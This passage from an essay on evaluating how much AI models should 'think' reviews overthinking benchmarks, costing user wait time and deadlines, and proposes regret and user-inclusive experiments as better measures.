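With thinking on, the Qwen model got 98.3 percent of the easy questions right, but it lost most of the credit because it used an average of 1,632 reasoning tokens on them. Some of this overthinking had superficial causes. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question led to about 42 more tokens of reasoning.

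Attempts to raise scores on one half of the questions often lowered scores on the other. Aggarwal and colleagues tried six combinations of a model and a method for shortening its reasoning, and five of them lowered accuracy on the hard half, by up to 13 points. A router did better, raising the average score of the Qwen3 models from 24.3 to 46.9. A router that always correctly identified which half a question came from would have reached 61.2.

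The scoring also implies a penalty for waiting. At 69 tokens a second, 1,000 tokens take about 14 seconds, so on the easy half a 14-second wait is as bad as a wrong answer. On the hard half, one model averaged 16,788 tokens, which would take about four minutes, and received no penalty because waiting doesn't affect the score there. Few users would mind the same wait so much more on an easy question than on a hard one.

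The benchmark also leaves out questions where thinking helps only a little. The researchers selected easy questions on which thinking is nearly useless and hard ones on which it is valuable. A model could therefore do very well by judging difficulty alone, which is a poor guide to when thinking helps in ordinary use.

### What newer tests add

In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of switching thinking on and off in six models, using five sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. They report accuracy and tokens separately, so readers can at least decide for themselves how to weigh one against the other. They call prompting a model to choose its own mode a "win-win" because Qwen3.5-9B scored 47.6 percent with 12,400 tokens per answer that way, against 40.9 percent with 16,400 when it always thought. But on their averages, this method gave both higher accuracy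 and fewer tokens for only two of the six models. This fits the weak results for self-routing in the tests of effort levels.

Qwen3.5-9B also did slightly worse when it always thought than when it never did. Overthinking could explain this, but so could a limit on output length. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave one model the same grade-school mathematics problems under different limits. It scored 0.08 percent with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off every answer. Comparisons of thinking times should therefore report how many answers were cut off.

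Other researchers examine the reasoning itself. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures how often a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it before stopping. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* found that 41 to 74 percent of the reasoning, depending on the model, came after the point of highest accuracy. The amount of waste also varied a lot when the same model answered the same question again, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a question needed thought.

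Another measure is the total bill divided by the number of right answers. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 cost 8.7 cents per right answer on competition mathematics with effort set to high, and 7.7 cents with the setting left out. This measure is easy to understand, but it counts a wrong answer only as wasted tokens, when for most users the other harm from a wrong answer is greater.

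### Adding the wait to the bill

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, the study of eight models by Sun and colleagues, puts a price on the user's time. Their formula is

full cost = bill + *w* × *N* / (3,600 × *r*)

where *w* is an hourly wage, *N* is the number of tokens the model writes, and *r* is how many it writes per second. They set *w* at $33.54, the average wage across all US occupations, so a second of waiting costs a little under a cent.

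The earlier response, with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer, costs 13 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price. At 69 tokens a second it takes about 48 seconds, which adds 45 cents for the user's time. The user's time is therefore more than three-quarters of the full cost of 58 cents.

Waits are longer for agents. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average bill at the highest level was $1.24, but the full cost was $4.62 because it included about six minutes of someone's time. Counting the wait can also change which strategy is cheaper. With GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench, trying low effort first led to a bill 8.2 percent higher than always using the highest level, but a full cost 5.1 percent lower.

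The formula leaves out the time an agent spends running tools or queuing for a server, so the real wait may be longer. More seriously, it leaves out the harm from wrong answers, though Sun and colleagues report the success rate separately. At the same wage, an error that would take half an hour of a user's time costs $16.77. If answers are right 80 percent of the time, the expected loss from errors is $3.35 per answer, far more than the 35 cents saved by answering in 2 seconds instead of 40.

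### Do users sit and wait?

Full-cost accounting also assumes that the user does nothing else while the model works, which is often wrong for programmers. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers at Microsoft Research who regularly run several AI coding sessions at once. On average, the developers estimated that 45 percent of their coding took place in parallel sessions, and waiting for one agent usually prompted them to start another. One said that with five or six sessions running, "it really becomes like you're doing full-time coding again."

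These developers are an extreme group, because the researchers recruited them for this habit. The habit also led them to miss moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, lose track of which session was doing what, and struggle to resume their work after an interruption. So such a user might lose one minute of useful time to a six-minute wait, or more than six if they return late and have to work out what happened.

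If the user loses only a quarter of the time spent waiting, the full cost of Sol's average task falls from $4.62 to about $2.09, and waiting makes up 40 percent of it instead of 73. That share affects the result as much as the wage does, but nobody has measured it well, so the calculation is less exact than it looks.

Asking users may not show whether the choice serves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random. Afterward the developers thought the tools had cut their time by 20 percent, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with the tools. Tools have improved a great deal since, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging where their time went. METR, the research organization that ran the study,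 found in a later experiment (METR, 2026) that some developers struggled even to report their hours, because they worked on unrelated tasks while an agent ran.

Activity records are an alternative. METR (2026) analyzed coding transcripts by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if several sessions were active. This method is sensible for measuring a working day, but ten-minute windows are far too coarse to measure a 40-second wait.

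### When a late answer is worthless

A wage also treats every second alike, although some answers lose all their value at a deadline. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied this with simulated laboratory decisions. A model sees measurements of a sample and must accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns roughly nothing. If the answer misses the deadline, the laboratory rejects the sample automatically. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they could calculate each decision's value exactly.

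One study compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, one that answered directly and one that used adaptive thinking at low effort. With a 60-second limit, thinking earned 0.123 more points per decision than answering directly. With a 2.1-second limit, the advantage was 0.005 points.

Separate averages for quality and speed can mislead. In the next experiment, the researchers recorded answers to 1,200 new decisions and checked which would have arrived within 2.1 seconds. Thinking answers were worth an average of 0.16 points more than automatic rejection, and 45 percent of them were on time. Multiplying these figures gives an estimated gain of 0.073 points per decision. The actual gain was only 0.023, because the late answers were worth 0.25 points more than rejection on average and the on-time ones only 0.05. In a more careful comparison within groups of similar decisions, multiplication still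 predicted about twice the actual gain.

The answers that met the deadline were worth so little because the model, with adaptive thinking on, had skipped reasoning in 96 percent of them. It had tended to reason on the decisions where its answer was worth most, as one would want, but those answers then missed the deadline and were discarded. The experiment can't show how much of their higher value came from the thinking and how much from the kind of decision that prompted it.

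Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the test on 300 more decisions. Separate averages again overstated the value of thinking, but the direct mode's lead at 2.1 seconds did not reappear. The error also depends on what happens when no answer arrives. If the laboratory had accepted late samples instead of rejecting them, separate averages would have understated the advantage of thinking at some deadlines. Evaluating an assistant therefore requires finding out what the user would do without it. A user who would have picked the right train anyway gains nothing from a correct answer, even a fast one.

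Arrival times measured on a quiet server may not hold on a busy one. When the researchers raised the number of simultaneous requests to a small Qwen model from 8 to 56, the share of answers produced with thinking that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79 percent to 1.4 percent. The effort level that suits a user may therefore depend on how busy the server is.

### Regret

A measure of whether the choice served the user has to combine the length of the wait, the chance of an error, and how much the wait and an error would each harm that user. One such measure is *regret*, the expected loss from what the assistant did minus the expected loss from the best thing it could have done for the same user.

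In the running example, a user who would lose half an hour to an error loses an average of 362 seconds with the 2-second answer and 184 with the 40-second one. Answering quickly therefore has a regret of 178 seconds. For a user who would lose only a minute, the averages are 14 and 45 seconds, so answering slowly has a regret of 31 seconds.

Evaluators should calculate regret from the chances of success at each effort level, not from the outcome of one attempt, because a quick answer will usually be right even when answering quickly was a bad choice.

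Suppose both users ask the question and the assistant thinks for only one of them. Whichever user it picks, average accuracy is 86 percent and the average wait is 21 seconds. But the two users lose a combined 198 seconds if it thinks for the one with more at stake, and 407 seconds if it thinks for the other. A benchmark that recorded only accuracy and tokens would give both choices the same score.

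### Four requests

The same thing can happen across different kinds of request. Suppose an assistant gets these four:

- A trivial one, for the capital of Australia. The quick answer is right 99 percent of the time and the slow one 99.5 percent, and an error wastes a minute.
- A hard one, about a clause in a contract. The quick answer is right 40 percent of the time and the slow one 85 percent, and an error wastes half an hour.
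- An urgent one, from someone whose train leaves in 30 seconds and who needs the platform. The quick answer is right 80 percent of the time and the slow one 92 percent, but the slow one comes too late. Missing the train wastes half an hour.
- An unanswerable one, about how much paint a bedroom needs, with no mention of its size. Any guess is right 10 percent of the time, and an error means a half-hour trip back to the shop. Asking for the size and then answering takes 24 seconds in all and is right 99 percent of the time.

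The table gives invented figures for the average seconds lost under four policies. Under one adaptive policy, the assistant considers only how difficult the request seems, so it thinks about every request except the one about the capital. Under the other, it also considers the user's situation, so it thinks only about the contract and asks about the bedroom.

| Request | Always fast | Always slow | Adapts to difficulty | Adapts to the user |
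|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 3 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard | 1,082 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| Urgent | 362 | 1,840 | 1,840 | 362 |
| Unanswerable | 1,622 | 1,660 | 1,660 | 42 |
| Average loss | 767 | 963 | 953 | 179 |
| Average regret | 588 | 783 | 774 | 0 |
| Accuracy as usually graded | 57.3% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |

The usual grading doesn't account for the train or give credit for asking a question, so it ranks the always-slow policy first, although that policy wastes the most time. The policy that adapts to difficulty is a close second on accuracy and wastes nearly as much time. A company that compared only these two would see that the adaptive policy reached nearly the same accuracy with fewer tokens, and might conclude that adaptive thinking was working.

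Most real requests are probably closer to the first row, which makes the problem even harder to see. If 97 of every 100 requests were trivial and the other three were one of each remaining kind, accuracy would be between 97 and 99 percent under all four policies. The always-slow policy would still waste about eight times as much time per request as the one that adapts to the user. Evaluators should therefore report regret for each kind of request as well as on average.

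### A test that includes the user

To calculate regret for real requests, researchers would need to know how well the assistant would have done at each effort level and how bad waiting and errors were for the person who asked. They could collect both from volunteers who share some of their conversations.

They can estimate the first by rerunning each request several times at every effort level, which is the only way to see the answers the user didn't get. This works best when the answer can be checked. For advice or a redrafted email, someone has to judge the results, preferably without knowing which effort level produced them. Reruns also can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. An agent must repeat its work in a sandbox so that it doesn't repeat real actions, such as sending a payment.

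Reruns soon become expensive. Showing that thinking raises accuracy on a single request from 80 to 92 percent would take more than 60 runs at each level. At Fable 5.2's price, the 40-second runs alone would cost about $7. Running many similar requests a few times each and pooling the results is cheaper, but gives less detail about individual requests. Testing agents costs even more. Sun and colleagues spent about $14,000 at list prices on their study, including $7,500 on benchmark runs. More than half of that $7,500 went on 44 software tasks, which they could afford to run only once per level.

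Researchers need to get how much a user minds waiting, and how much they mind errors, from a source other than the assistant. If they used the assistant's own guess about the user, the assistant would always appear to have chosen well. *JAUNT* (2025), a study of how to route requests to outside tools, does this correctly by giving users separate weights for waiting and for success and hiding both from the system that makes the choice.

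The researchers could ask a random sample of real users, before any answer appears, how long they could comfortably wait and what they would lose if the answer was wrong. Since people misjudge both, the researchers could check the replies against a paid choice between quick and slow answers, like the one suggested earlier. Both methods miss users who don't realize how much depends on the answer, but a follow-up a week later might identify them.

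Reruns also can't show how people react to waiting, so the third part is an experiment. With users' consent, the researchers would randomly raise or lower the effort by one level on some requests. They could also delay some quick answers until slower ones would have arrived. This would separate the effect of better answers from the effect of delay, which Tan and colleagues found can make an answer seem more thoughtful.

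Such an experiment has to be large because a few serious errors cause most of the losses. In the earlier example with two kinds of user, thinking saves an average of 32 seconds per question. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 2,000 requests per group for a single kind of question.

Users who are asked for consent could withhold their urgent or important requests, which are the ones where the choice matters most. In METR's later experiment, between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Changing the effort by only one level should make people less reluctant. The researchers should also count the withheld requests and ask a few volunteers why they held them back, since a result from the other requests may apply only to questions nobody was worried about.

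Finally, the researchers would record what happened after the answer. Ratings show whether the user was pleased. Later corrections, such as a reverted code change or a message that begins "that was wrong", reveal some of the errors that ratings miss. Records of whether the user sent the draft or ran the code show which errors could have done harm, since a wrong answer that everyone ignored wasted only the time spent waiting for it. But an error that nobody notices leads to no correction, and the user may rely on it completely, so experts would have to check a random sample of the answers that drew no complaint.

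This last part is also the most intrusive. To learn whether someone acted on an answer about a medicine or a contract, researchers may need to look at messages, purchases or documents outside the assistant, which may contain other people's information. Reruns are less intrusive, but they still require keeping private conversations and putting them through the model again. Volunteers could approve each request before it enters the study, and researchers could keep only the scores and delete the text. Both precautions would lose information, especially about health, money and work, where people are least willing to share and a wrong answer may do the most damage.
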